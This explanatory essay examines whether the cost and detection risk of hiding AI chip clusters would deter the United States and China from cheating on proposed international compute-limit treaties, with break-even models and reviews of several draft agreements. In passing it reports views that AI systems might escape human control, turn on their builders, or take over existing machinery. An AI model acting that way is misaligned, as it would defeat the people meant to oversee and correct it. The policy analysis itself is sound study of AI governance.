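# Does the cost of hiding AI computing deter great powers, or only smaller states?

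## Limits on AI computing and the penalties for hiding a cluster

Developers train the most capable AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers inside a program until its outputs improve. This takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, linked together in a cluster. Several research groups have proposed that states agree to limit this computing power, to slow or stop the development of systems that might escape human control or upset the balance of military power. A government could cheat by signing the agreement, opening its known clusters to inspection and building another in secret. The secret cluster would cost more than an open one, and other states might find it. The expense and the risk of discovery might deter a poor or vulnerable state without deterring the United States or China, where most frontier AI development takes place.

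No agreement limiting AI computing power is in force in December 2026, and none appears close. Shortly before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. The two leaders set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but they signed nothing binding on AI, according to Mills (2026) in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. After a further meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In AsiaOne's report, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he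 described American export controls on China but no shared limit on chips or training.

### Why the proposals limit computing power

AI systems need data, algorithms and computing power. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge computing power the easiest of the three to place under controls that other states can check, because it depends on chips, which are physical objects. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and carry across a border unnoticed.

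AI chips also depend on very few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, infer that inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to the building where it ends up. With this method, called chip accounting, a missing chip leaves a gap in the count. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommended tracking chips over searching for secret data centers because covert sites may be hard to find and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

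The scale of frontier work also makes it easier to write narrow rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, confines its proposals to the use of thousands of chips for several months. Rules at that level would not apply to universities or most businesses.

Limiting computing power is an indirect way to limit what AI systems can do. The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can reliably predict them before training. A fixed limit on computing would also allow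 more capable systems over time as algorithms improve. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 370 in three years, and a cheat would have much less to hide. Their draft therefore restricts algorithm research as well as chips.

### What parties would declare, and what a cheat would hide

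A compute threshold is the amount of computing power above which an agreement requires declaration or forbids use. Drafters express it either as the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run (FLOP) or as the speed of a cluster in operations per second. The usual unit for adding up chips of different speeds is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion operations per second. A chip twice as fast counts as two. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any private person would spend on them.

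Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical thresholds in four, all from 2025: the draft by Scher and colleagues, a plan for a global "pause button" by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives their thresholds, with cluster speeds converted into H100-equivalents.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Licence or monitoring for clusters above | Ban on clusters above |
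|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 H100-equivalents | no figure |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 100 | about 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

How hard a breach is to hide depends partly on the limit, which varies between drafts. Under the strictest draft, keeping a few dozen chips in an unreported room is a breach. The loosest would let a government run several hundred without a licence, so it would have reason to hide only a much larger installation.

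A declared cluster is one that its owner has reported to the other parties and opened to their monitoring. Scher and colleagues would give each state 120 days to gather every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into such facilities and hand over a register listing the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. States have made similar disclosures before. The naval powers exchanged inventories of their capital ships under the Washington Treaty of 1922, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their strategic arms under the START treaty of 1991. Using only public sources, the research group Epoch AI has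 identified facilities that house about 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or some three million. If states declared sites of that kind, other governments would learn little that they could not find out already.

Monitoring is harder than declaration. Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centers compute, but would be able to after about five years of serious effort.

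A hidden cluster is one that a party conceals from the others in breach of the agreement. Baker and colleagues treat it separately from the misuse of a known data center, where the cheat has to deceive monitors who know the building and can check what its chips are doing. To hide a cluster, the cheat has to conceal the chips, the site, the electricity supply and the people who build and run it. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that other states could not fully rule out hidden clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think clusters at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

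Whether a cluster in that range is worth having depends on what its owner wants to do with it. A frontier cluster is one large enough to develop models near the best of its time, and the size required keeps growing as long as anyone is free to build openly. If an agreement holds everyone else at their current level, a cheater could get ahead with a much smaller cluster.

A state can also attempt an open breakout, in which it leaves the agreement or violates it in plain view and uses its declared chips as it likes. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls, sanctions and, if those fail, direct disruption of the project.

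### Four parts of the concealment penalty

The concealment penalty is everything a state loses by hiding a cluster instead of building it openly. A hidden cluster costs more, is smaller, takes longer to build and carries a risk of exposure.

A secret builder loses money because it cannot simply choose the cheapest suppliers, sites and power. The cost premium, *m*, measures this loss as the price of a hidden cluster divided by the price of an open one of equal computing power. If an open cluster costs $1 billion and its hidden equivalent costs $3 billion, *m* is 3.

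A larger cluster is easier for other states to notice, so a state hiding one settles for less computing power than it could assemble openly. Spending more on chips and buildings doesn't make a large installation small, so no budget fully removes this constraint.

Hiding a cluster causes delay because construction is slower and a smaller cluster takes longer to complete the same training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to complete a run of 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years, which is why they consider clusters of that size tolerable without monitoring. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need little more than a day for 10²⁴ FLOP, about four months for 10²⁶ and more than three years for 10²⁷. These are minimum times, since real clusters run well below their rated speed. The delay for a cheat therefore ranges from trivial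 at the lowest proposed limit to severe at the highest.

Exposure combines the probability that other parties find the cluster before it delivers its benefit (the detection probability, *p*) with the consequences if other states act on what they find. Staff are one source of detection, and Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence work among their main layers of verification. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the response starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions and can escalate to measures that disrupt the project. Other states will not consider all of these measures against every offender, so the consequences depend on who has cheated.

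A builder can accept a smaller cluster to reduce exposure, or a longer wait to lower the price. So there is no single cost of hiding to compare with a national budget.

### Three advantages of a great power

"Great powers" here means the United States and China. Scher and colleagues make them the founding members of the council that would govern the proposed agreement, and give each a veto, because no agreement would work without both. The two countries have three advantages over smaller states, and each weakens a different part of the penalty.

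Money lets a state absorb the cost premium. Chips help with size and delay, since a state that already owns a large stock can hold some back without crippling its open industry. The existing stock matters because, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, if inspectors track all new production, the only chips left to find are those that existed when the agreement began. Their figures put China's stock at 1.12 million chips. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would take about 9 percent of that stock, and a state with 50,000 chips could not build one that size. Protection from punishment reduces the last part of the penalty, the risk of being found and punished, but only by making punishment less likely. A nuclear arsenal does not make a cluster harder to find, but it makes other states more reluctant to bomb the site, and a large economy makes sanctions expensive for those who impose them.

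Other states have only some of these advantages. A rich Gulf monarchy such as the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia could pay a several-fold premium out of its sovereign wealth, but it has no nuclear weapons and buys its advanced chips from foreign suppliers whose governments can cut it off. North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after leaving the treaty that forbade them, and an attack on its territory would carry enormous risks, but its economy is small and heavily sanctioned and it has no domestic source of advanced chips. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and a far bigger economy than North Korea's, but it lacks AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten's breakdown doesn't list Russia separately, and includes any chips it owns in a residual group of 3.36 million that belong to smaller companies and unknown owners worldwide.

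The two great powers are also unequal, because an agreement that froze the world's stock of chips would leave China less to divert than the United States. China's 1.12 million chips are less than 6 percent of the world total, and chips are the weakest of its three advantages. Bessent said in November that the most advanced Nvidia chip Chinese buyers could license was the second-tier H200, and that China's own chip industry was "probably many years behind". He was defending American export policy, but the chip count is consistent with his claim.

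A "smaller" state is therefore simply one that lacks at least one of the three, and the one it lacks determines which part of the penalty can deter it. A high premium might stop North Korea but barely affect Abu Dhabi, while the threat of sanctions or an air strike might stop Abu Dhabi but barely affect North Korea. Tight chip accounting might hold back Russia when neither of the others would. The United States and China have some way of dealing with all of these, so the question is whether any part of the penalty, perhaps the limit on size or the risk of being found, is still large enough to deter them too.

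## Four views on what would deter a state from hiding a cluster

Writers on limits to AI computing disagree about what would deter a great power from hiding a cluster. Some emphasize the cost of hiding it, some the chance of discovery, some the punishment that might follow, and some how little a state would gain from a cluster small enough to hide. Most combine two or more of these views.

### Price

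A frontier cluster is among the most expensive things a government can build, and hiding it multiplies the cost. The money has to come from something else the government wants, such as its armed forces or its declared AI programme. A rich government might accept that sacrifice for a small site, but according to this argument, almost none would for a site near the frontier.

Secrecy also limits how much even a rich government can spend. Large purchases pass through ministries, contractors and banks, where people can notice a large sum with no stated purpose even if they know nothing about AI. Cost also has the advantage of deterring a state before it builds anything, without the need for inspectors or for another state willing to punish cheating.

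Nobody appears to argue in print that price alone would deter a state from hiding a cluster. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) comes close when it calls the kind of hidden site it examines "strategically uneconomic", but it concedes that a state willing to accept the extra cost and delay could plausibly build one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which produced the strictest of the draft treaties, has also tried to make cheating more expensive. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change to the rule on which clusters a state must register that nearly doubles the cost of one kind of secret training. The stated reason is that a more expensive operation requires more financial manipulation and more secrecy, so other states are more likely to notice it. By this reasoning,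 cost deters mainly by making cheating easier to catch, and a government able to spend large sums secretly would have less to fear from it.

The pure view also has to account for what a great power can afford. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* concluded that a unified US national project could speed up AI development very substantially, and that for a while it would run short of chips before electricity. Epoch AI had an open project in mind, which would not need to disguise its power supply or invoices. The analysis therefore supports the claim that the United States could pay for an open project, but doesn't show how much more it would pay to hide one.

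### Detection

Some people think the risk of detection would deter even the United States or China. Either country could afford to hide a cluster, they say, but money wouldn't remove the traces. Somebody has to make and sell the chips and build the site, and the staff's former colleagues would notice that they had left.

Aaron Scher, lead author on MIRI's draft treaty, makes this case at length in MIRI's reply to the objection that China would sign an agreement, start a secret project and never be caught. He splits the problem into verification, which establishes whether a state is following the rules, and enforcement, which prevents or punishes breaches. Most of the reply is about verification, and he discusses chips and researchers separately.

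The plan for chips is to monitor as many existing ones as possible and to rely on chip accounting for new ones. Inspectors might install cameras, count components at successive stages of production and confirm that defective parts are disposed of. Scher acknowledges that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, but he still thinks monitoring production is feasible. He expects these measures to locate the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. Some would escape, for instance because a state set them aside before it signed. The upper end of his guess at how many is fifty times the lower end, and he says that nobody knows. The hidden stock would shrink over time because chips wear out and a cheating state could not easily replace them, although Scher knew of no good estimate of how fast this happens.

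His argument about researchers assumes that progress depends on a small number of them. He guesses that if the 500 most important people stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its current rate, and he thinks two determined governments could keep track of 500 people. They could also place auditors inside companies. If OpenAI gave up research and only built products from existing models, American and Chinese auditors could work on its premises to confirm this. American nuclear power plants already have resident inspectors from the federal regulator.

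This half of the reply is weaker now than the half about chips. Scher wrote that, as far as he knew, AI systems were not yet good enough to drive AI research, and warned that verification would get harder once they were. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so a hidden project needs fewer of the people inspectors would watch.

Counting chips would also not be enough to control research. Scher cites early work finding that about two-thirds of recent algorithmic innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s, the level at which MIRI's draft begins to require monitoring. He proposes a list of approved techniques as a partial remedy. Anyone training a model above a certain size on declared chips would report the code to inspectors, who would treat an unlisted technique as evidence of forbidden research. A state could then no longer use its declared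 clusters to test ideas at scale for a hidden one.

Others who trust detection rely most on evidence that doesn't depend on the size of the building. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide many small clusters "if they have the chips to begin with", and that condition is their reason for counting chips. Inspections for undeclared sites become less effective if developers spread their work over relatively small clusters, but Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers, and records of who has held each chip since it was made, to remain useful even then.

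The best-known plan for a deal between Washington and Beijing rests on a similar confidence. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published in July 2026, is both a scenario and a recommendation. In its main branch, Plan A, the United States and China slow AI development together and delay superintelligence until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of *AI 2040*, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal has to work even if each side expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. The two governments would take joint control of chip production, trace existing chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and move them into data centers that both sides audit. Alexander thinks most of the tracing would be easy, because most chips sit in installations the size of small cities.

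Koopmanschap and Barten agree that deterrence depends on finding hidden capacity, but they are less sure that inspectors could find it. If inspectors can't, a treaty monitors only the chips that its members choose to show. Even a high probability of detection may not deter a state that thinks detection is unlikely. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) treats the level of detection a treaty should aim for as largely a political decision, to be based on how the evader perceives the balance of risk and reward. A government that overrates its own secrecy would hide a cluster even if discovery was likely. Visible inspections would therefore deter it more than an equally effective spy it didn't know about.

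### Punishment

On one view, chip counts and inspections deter a state from hiding a cluster only if it expects discovery to bring a response that hurts it. The great powers are the least likely to face such a response because they have nuclear weapons and large economies. Each could presumably also use its veto under MIRI's draft treaty to block measures against itself.

None of the main writers on AI agreements defends the pure version of this view, that detection alone has no deterrent effect. Its supporters would have to draw mostly on what others leave out. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis at detection and say that they do not specify what response should follow or what it would take for that response to deter.

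Scher thinks an agreement could use both deterrence by denial, which stops an action from succeeding, and deterrence by punishment, which threatens severe penalties for attempting it. In his view, leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would threaten to destroy another state's AI infrastructure unless it accepted monitoring, even if that state regarded such an attack as grounds for military retaliation. He calls the result "verification at gunpoint". MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty also warns that states that understand the danger may use force before any agreement exists. If either is right, nuclear weapons protect a cheating state less than they would in an ordinary dispute, because the state threatening it believes that holding back could be fatal too.

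But the threat has to be believable before leaders have shown that they are this afraid. Scher accepts that the political will for his proposals does not exist today. His prediction is about governments that already share at least part of MIRI's view of the risk, so it gives little indication of how they would treat a hidden Chinese or American cluster while they remained unconvinced.

Plan A tries to build the punishment into the agreement through what it calls Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each side could destroy the other's AI computing power, but would lose its own as a result. Kokotajlo wants the data centers built under the deal to be destroyed if it collapses, so that nobody starts the next race with more chips than they had before the deal.

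In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critic of the plan doubts that governments would accept such a threat or could use it. The plan's only procedure for settling disputes short of destruction is for leaders to bargain and threaten one another, and the critic asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A government might also carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by wrecking both countries' stocks of chips. Nuclear deterrence also benefits from a clear signal, because radar can show that missiles are in the air, while the signal of danger from AI might be the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree.

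In a reply, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors defends its lack of structure. They argue that openness about research, combined with the threat of destruction, would be better than the present situation even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, and that the plan could adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one.

The critic's point about signals applies less to a hidden cluster than to a dangerous line of research. An undeclared building full of AI chips breaks the agreement whatever the chips are computing, so no panel has to judge how risky the work is. Mutual destruction has a different weakness against hidden clusters, which does not come up in the exchange. Suppose the United States answered a hidden Chinese cluster by triggering the destruction of both sides' declared chips. Unless it could also destroy the hidden cluster, it would make that cluster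 more valuable by removing most of its competition.

Threats also depend on detection. Arnold (2025) raises this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, which criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under that proposal, states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. A state has to see a rival's project in time to sabotage it, and Arnold thinks this kind of deterrence is harder than the proposal acknowledges.

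Those who trust detection also argue that exposure can hurt a cheating state even if nobody coerces it. The other side can stop honouring the agreement, which requires no bombing and little courage. The harm depends on how much the cheating state wanted the agreement. Astral Codex Ten argues that China has a strong reason to want one because it is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A Chinese government that reasoned this way would lose the tie if the Americans discovered its hidden cluster and resumed racing. The leader in the race would lose less if racing resumed, though it would again face the danger that persuaded it to sign.

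### A small gain

The remaining view is that a great power could afford to hide a cluster, might escape detection and might go unpunished, but that cheating would still not be worth the risk because the hidden cluster would achieve so little. A state with a large declared programme would endanger that programme, and the agreement that protects it, for a small addition to its computing power.

The AI Futures Project expects that under its own proposal, Plan A, a hidden project would fall further behind every year. Declared computing power would continue to grow and would drive most progress, while the two governments tried to slow the discovery of better algorithms. A hidden project could use new algorithms, since developers would have to publish them, but it would not get the new chips. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled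 chips could not keep pace with the transparent ones. Astral Codex Ten similarly argues that uncounted chips would need more than a decade to give their owner a decisive advantage, and that the two governments should have got what they wanted from the deal by then.

A different treaty could make the same cluster far more useful. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader proposed that the two governments dismantle the chip industry instead of managing its growth. Someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors replied that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A but might gain one after a shutdown, because no one else would be making progress. During a decade of fruitless negotiations, the secret project might improve its algorithms by a factor of ten or a hundred and come within a few years of automating AI research.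 The respondent added that the outcome was not obvious.

The commenter replied that most of the hidden chips would break after about five years of use, and that the cheat could not replace them with the industry gone. The commenter added that even a system smarter than anything else in the world would need robots, factories and more chips before it could give its owner much power, and other states would notice these in a world that had none. Under Plan A, by contrast, a hidden system could try to take over machinery that already existed. On this account, a small cluster is more dangerous inside a booming AI economy than after a shutdown, the reverse of what the plan's author suggested. The author compares the hidden project with declared AI systems, while the commenter asks what a very capable system could do once built.

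In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson disputes the claim that a defector would have to progress slowly. Under Plan A, companies publish their new algorithms and a consortium of states decides which are too dangerous to use. Over the years this creates a public stock of forbidden techniques, and a defector could gain a large advantage almost at once by adopting all of them. The objection is strongest for an open breakout, in which the defector can run these techniques on all its declared chips. But a hidden project could also read the published work, so it would not have to discover anything itself.

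Someone might also find a method that needs very little computing power. In the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one participant replied that sudden improvements that work with far less computing power than the frontier have been rare, and that they would worry more if there were some reason to expect more of them under Plan A. That is a fair reply to the fear of an unexpected breakthrough, but it doesn't address Davidson's point, which concerns techniques everyone already knows.

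If governments can't tell how far a secret project has got, they can't tell how much a cheat stands to gain either. Scher discusses one remedy in his reply for MIRI. International authorities could run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as they thought a cheat might have, and see how far it progressed. He sometimes sees this as ordinary security testing, and sometimes as a dangerous pursuit of a threat that may not exist.

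This view may hold for a great power, but it offers little reassurance about other states. The United States would weigh a modest hidden cluster against the enormous declared programme it could lose, while a state with little or no declared programme would have almost nothing to weigh against the same cluster. If small gains were the only deterrent, they would hold back the two countries that the other penalties are least likely to stop, but leave smaller states with a stronger motive to cheat.

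### Would fear of AI remove the motive to cheat?

All four views assume that a state would want a hidden cluster if it could get one cheaply and safely. The commenter who wanted to dismantle the chip industry questioned this too. The commenter argued that if there were enough political will for such a step, or for Plan A, Washington and Beijing would be afraid of AI and neither would want a covert project. The commenter could not see who else could hide 100,000 chips. Each government would also know that espionage would probably expose the project, and that rivals who had just destroyed their own chip-making machines would very likely bomb it.

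Another commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread disputed this game theory, arguing that each country has an incentive to defect because it can gain a geopolitical advantage by developing AI more powerful than would be best for the two together. If both think AI is very dangerous, they will agree on a lower cap but still be tempted to exceed it.

Suppose that one more step in capability brings a state a benefit *b* and a danger *d*, measured in the same units. A state that takes the step alone also gains an advantage over its rival worth *a*. Two states that choose a cap together will raise it until the danger of the next step equals the benefit, so at the cap *b* = *d*. A state that secretly goes one step further gains *a* + *b* − *d*, which equals *a* at the cap. If both states become more frightened, *d* rises and they lower the cap until *b* and *d* are equal again, so the gain from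 cheating is still *a*.

The argument fails when the cap cannot be lowered further. If the two states have halted all development and still believe the next step is so dangerous that *d* exceeds *a* + *b*, neither gains by taking it, even in secret. The first commenter is therefore right about a complete halt between governments that expect the next advance to be catastrophic. But because capabilities are hard to predict, treaty drafters set limits well below the point of expected danger. A government that expects catastrophe only several steps ahead might therefore believe it could cheat by going slightly past the limit and still stop in time.

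A participant in the thread objected that countries sometimes have honour, and keep commitments even when they would gain by breaking them. The reply was that fear determines which limit the two sides think best, whereas honour, along with collusion and transparency, determines whether that limit holds.

Kokotajlo gives the fearful side a better argument in the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise. He says nuclear weapons are much less dangerous to the country that owns them than AI would be, because the chance of an arsenal exploding on its owner is tiny, while he thinks that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on the people who built them. The cheating state would therefore bear much of *d* itself, whether or not anyone found the cluster. A secret project might also be worse at controlling what it built, because it would have fewer people and no outside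 scrutiny.

He adds that a president could not use nuclear weapons to become dictator of the United States, whereas superintelligence would be extremely effective in internal political struggles. He offers this as a reason for Americans to want a deal, but it could make a leader who expected to be in control less willing to accept one. Another commenter in the AI Futures Project's thread similarly complains that the plan lumps China together with the Communist Party, Xi Jinping and his inner circle, although the country's leaders may not want what would be best for it. A danger that would deter a nation acting as one might therefore not deter those leaders.

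A government may also be frightened enough to sign a mutual deal but not enough to abstain alone. One participant imagined that two rival governments had both learned of an extremely efficient way to build superintelligence, and that each could use it without the other's knowledge. The participant thought both might still refuse because they feared losing control of the result, but considered this a significantly higher bar than joining a mutual deal. Without a deal, a government would have to hold back with no concession from its rival, while suspecting that the rival was secretly going ahead.

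Fear is therefore a weak deterrent against going slightly past the limit, and a stronger one when the next step looks fatal. It does more by strengthening the other deterrents. A government that trusts itself to handle a dangerous system rarely trusts its rival to do the same, so it has strong reason to pay for inspections, accept them on its own soil and threaten force over a cluster it finds abroad.

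### Where the views part

A different factual question divides each pair of views.

| Views | Factual question | A "yes" favours |
|---|---|---|
| Price and detection | Would a great power refuse to pay for a hidden cluster that it was sure nobody would find? | Price |
| Price and punishment | Have governments that expected no punishment given up secret weapons programmes because of the cost? | Price |
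| Price and small gain | With unlimited money, could a state hide a cluster large enough to rival the declared ones? | Price |
| Detection and punishment | Does a great power lose something it values when others find its cluster, even if nobody coerces it? | Detection |
| Detection and small gain | Would other states probably find even a cluster small enough to fit within the error of a chip count? | Detection |
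| Punishment and small gain | Would the largest cluster a great power could hide add much to what its declared programme already gives it? | Punishment |

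## How cost and the risk of detection enter the decision to cheat

A government deciding whether to hide a cluster has to weigh the cost of hiding it, the chance of discovery, the loss if it is discovered and the gain if it stays hidden. A simple inequality shows how a change in one of these affects how much the others matter.

### The break-even detection probability

Let *B* be the value to a state of a hidden cluster that stays hidden until it has done its work, and *K* the price of an open cluster of equal computing power. The hidden cluster costs *mK*, where *m* is the cost premium. With probability *p*, other states find it in time. The benefit then never arrives and the state suffers a further loss *S*, which includes sanctions, sabotage and the collapse of an agreement it may have valued. It spends *mK* in either case. If compliance counts as zero, secret cheating pays on average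 when

(1 − *p*)*B* − *mK* − *pS* > 0.

Gathering the terms in *p* and solving gives the break-even detection probability:

*p\** = (*B* − *mK*) / (*B* + *S*).

A state gains by cheating if the chance of discovery, *p*, is below *p\**. A low *p\** therefore helps the treaty, because even a modest chance of discovery deters cheating. The financial part of the concealment penalty enters through *m*. The limit on size and the delay both lower *B*, and the delay also gives other states longer to look.

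Even when the inequality holds, a state will cheat secretly only if it can afford *mK* and prefers secret cheating to both open breakout and compliance.

The figures in this table are invented, in billions of dollars, with *K* fixed at 20.

| Benefit *B* | Loss *S* | *p\** at *m* = 1 | *p\** at *m* = 3 | *p\** at *m* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
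| 100 | 500 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

In the first row, making the cluster five times as expensive lowers *p\** by only eight percentage points. Doubling the loss at a premium of 3 lowers *p\** by about fifteen. But a state with only 10 to spend cannot buy the cluster at any of these premiums, even if there were no risk of detection.

The premium matters much more when the benefit is small. With *B* at 100, a fivefold premium uses up the entire gain, so the state does not cheat even if it has no chance of being caught. When the stakes are enormous, *p\** depends on little besides the ratio of gain to loss. A premium that would deter a government expecting a modest military advantage will therefore hardly affect one that expects a hidden cluster to decide the balance of world power.

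The calculation so far assumes that discovery ends the project. But other states might find a great power's cluster and be unable to close it. The cheating state then keeps *B* even if it is caught, and the break-even probability becomes (*B* − *mK*)/*S*. With *B* and *S* at 500 and a premium of 3, that probability rises from 0.44 to 0.88. If *S* is below 440, even certain discovery does not deter the state. Two states with the same hiding costs and the same inspectors could therefore choose differently if only one of them can be forced to stop.

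Open breakout changes this analysis only when it would itself bring a net gain. Suppose that gain were 100 for the state in the first row. At a premium of 3, that state would cheat secretly if *p* were below 0.34 and break out openly if *p* were higher. Better inspections would then change the form of the breach without preventing it. A fast response can hold back an open breakout. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that once one side's defection is discovered, the other can abandon the agreement too, which keeps the first from building a large lead. If verification worked almost in real time, the defector would have to complete its decisive action very quickly, perhaps within hours.

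Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a threshold of the same form for a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds and 1.0 from the race that follows discovery. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a detection probability above 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent, deters cheating. These values are illustrative as well.

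With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that tried anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time. A tax office can tolerate that rate because it deals with thousands of people and most of them stop cheating, but an agreement between two great powers may not survive a single successful violation. By Gan's formula, reducing the success rate to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring as deterrence alone.

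### Buying secrecy

So far *m* and *p* have been separate numbers, but a state pays the premium largely to lower *p*. Raising *m* by one costs *K*, and lowering *p* by one percentage point saves 1% of *B* + *S*. Extra spending is worthwhile as long as each additional unit of *m* lowers *p* by more than *K*/(*B* + *S*), which is two percentage points when *B* and *S* are both 500. This threshold falls as *B* + *S* grows, so states with more at stake will spend more on secrecy.

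Little is known about how much spending on concealment reduces the chance of detection. Koopmanschap and Barten say their own analysis under-investigates active concealment, among other subjects. The detection probabilities in the next table are therefore invented. They fall quickly at first as spending rises, then level off. *B* and *S* are both 500, and *K* is 20.

| Premium *m* | Total price | *p* | *p\** | Expected gain |
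|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.48 | −420 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.45 | 0.44 | −10 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 8 | 160 | 0.36 | 0.34 | −20 |

In this case, cheating is worthwhile only at a premium of 5. A state that can spend 100 could hide the cluster well enough to justify the gamble, while a state that can spend 60 could build it but not hide it that well. A high cost can therefore deter a state that could afford to build the cluster, because it leaves too little money for concealment.

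The risk of detection also depends on how a state cheats. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is roughly as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check is, because a rational cheat will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught. They allow an exception when that route is especially costly. A rich state might pay for it anyway, while a poorer one has to use a cheaper and more exposed route, so *p* would differ between the two states even with the same inspectors.

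A state cannot keep lowering *p* by spending more, because a larger project needs more staff and suppliers. Suppose each person who knows about a cluster independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it. The chance of exposure by at least one of *n* people is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 18 percent for 200 people, 39 percent for 500 and 63 percent for 1,000. With a break-even probability of 0.44, cheating stops being worthwhile at about 580 people. Real leaks aren't independent, since one defector may expose a whole network and one competent security service may protect everybody, but it is hard to dispute that the risk rises with the number of people who know. A bigger cluster also increases *B*, so the state has to choose a size at which the extra benefit still outweighs the extra risk of exposure.

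Delay may also deter cheating, even by a government that is quite willing to wait, because it gives other states more time to find the cluster. If they have a 15 percent chance of finding it in any year, their chance is 39 percent over three years and 48 percent over four. The same state would cheat if the project took three years and comply if it took four.

### When a constraint is binding

Economists call a constraint binding if relaxing it alone would change the decision. The budget is binding for the state with only 10 to spend, which would make the same decision even if inspectors could detect nothing.

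A rich state with *B* and *S* at 500, a premium of 3 and a detection probability of 0.60 would comply, because 0.60 is above its *p\** of 0.44. The premium adds 40 to the state's costs but is not binding, because removing it would raise *p\** only to 0.48 and the state would still comply. Removing the punishment would raise *p\** to 0.88, and the state would cheat. It would also cheat if *p* fell below 0.44. Detection and punishment are therefore both binding, and a treaty needs both to deter this state. At a detection probability of 0.46, the premium would be binding as well.

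*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study of how to keep dangerous AI capabilities from untrustworthy actors, concludes that raising the cost of acquiring a capability affects actors for whom the benefit of having it is close to the cost. Higher costs also delay acquisition for only a limited time, because the cost of reproducing a capability tends to fall once someone has demonstrated it.

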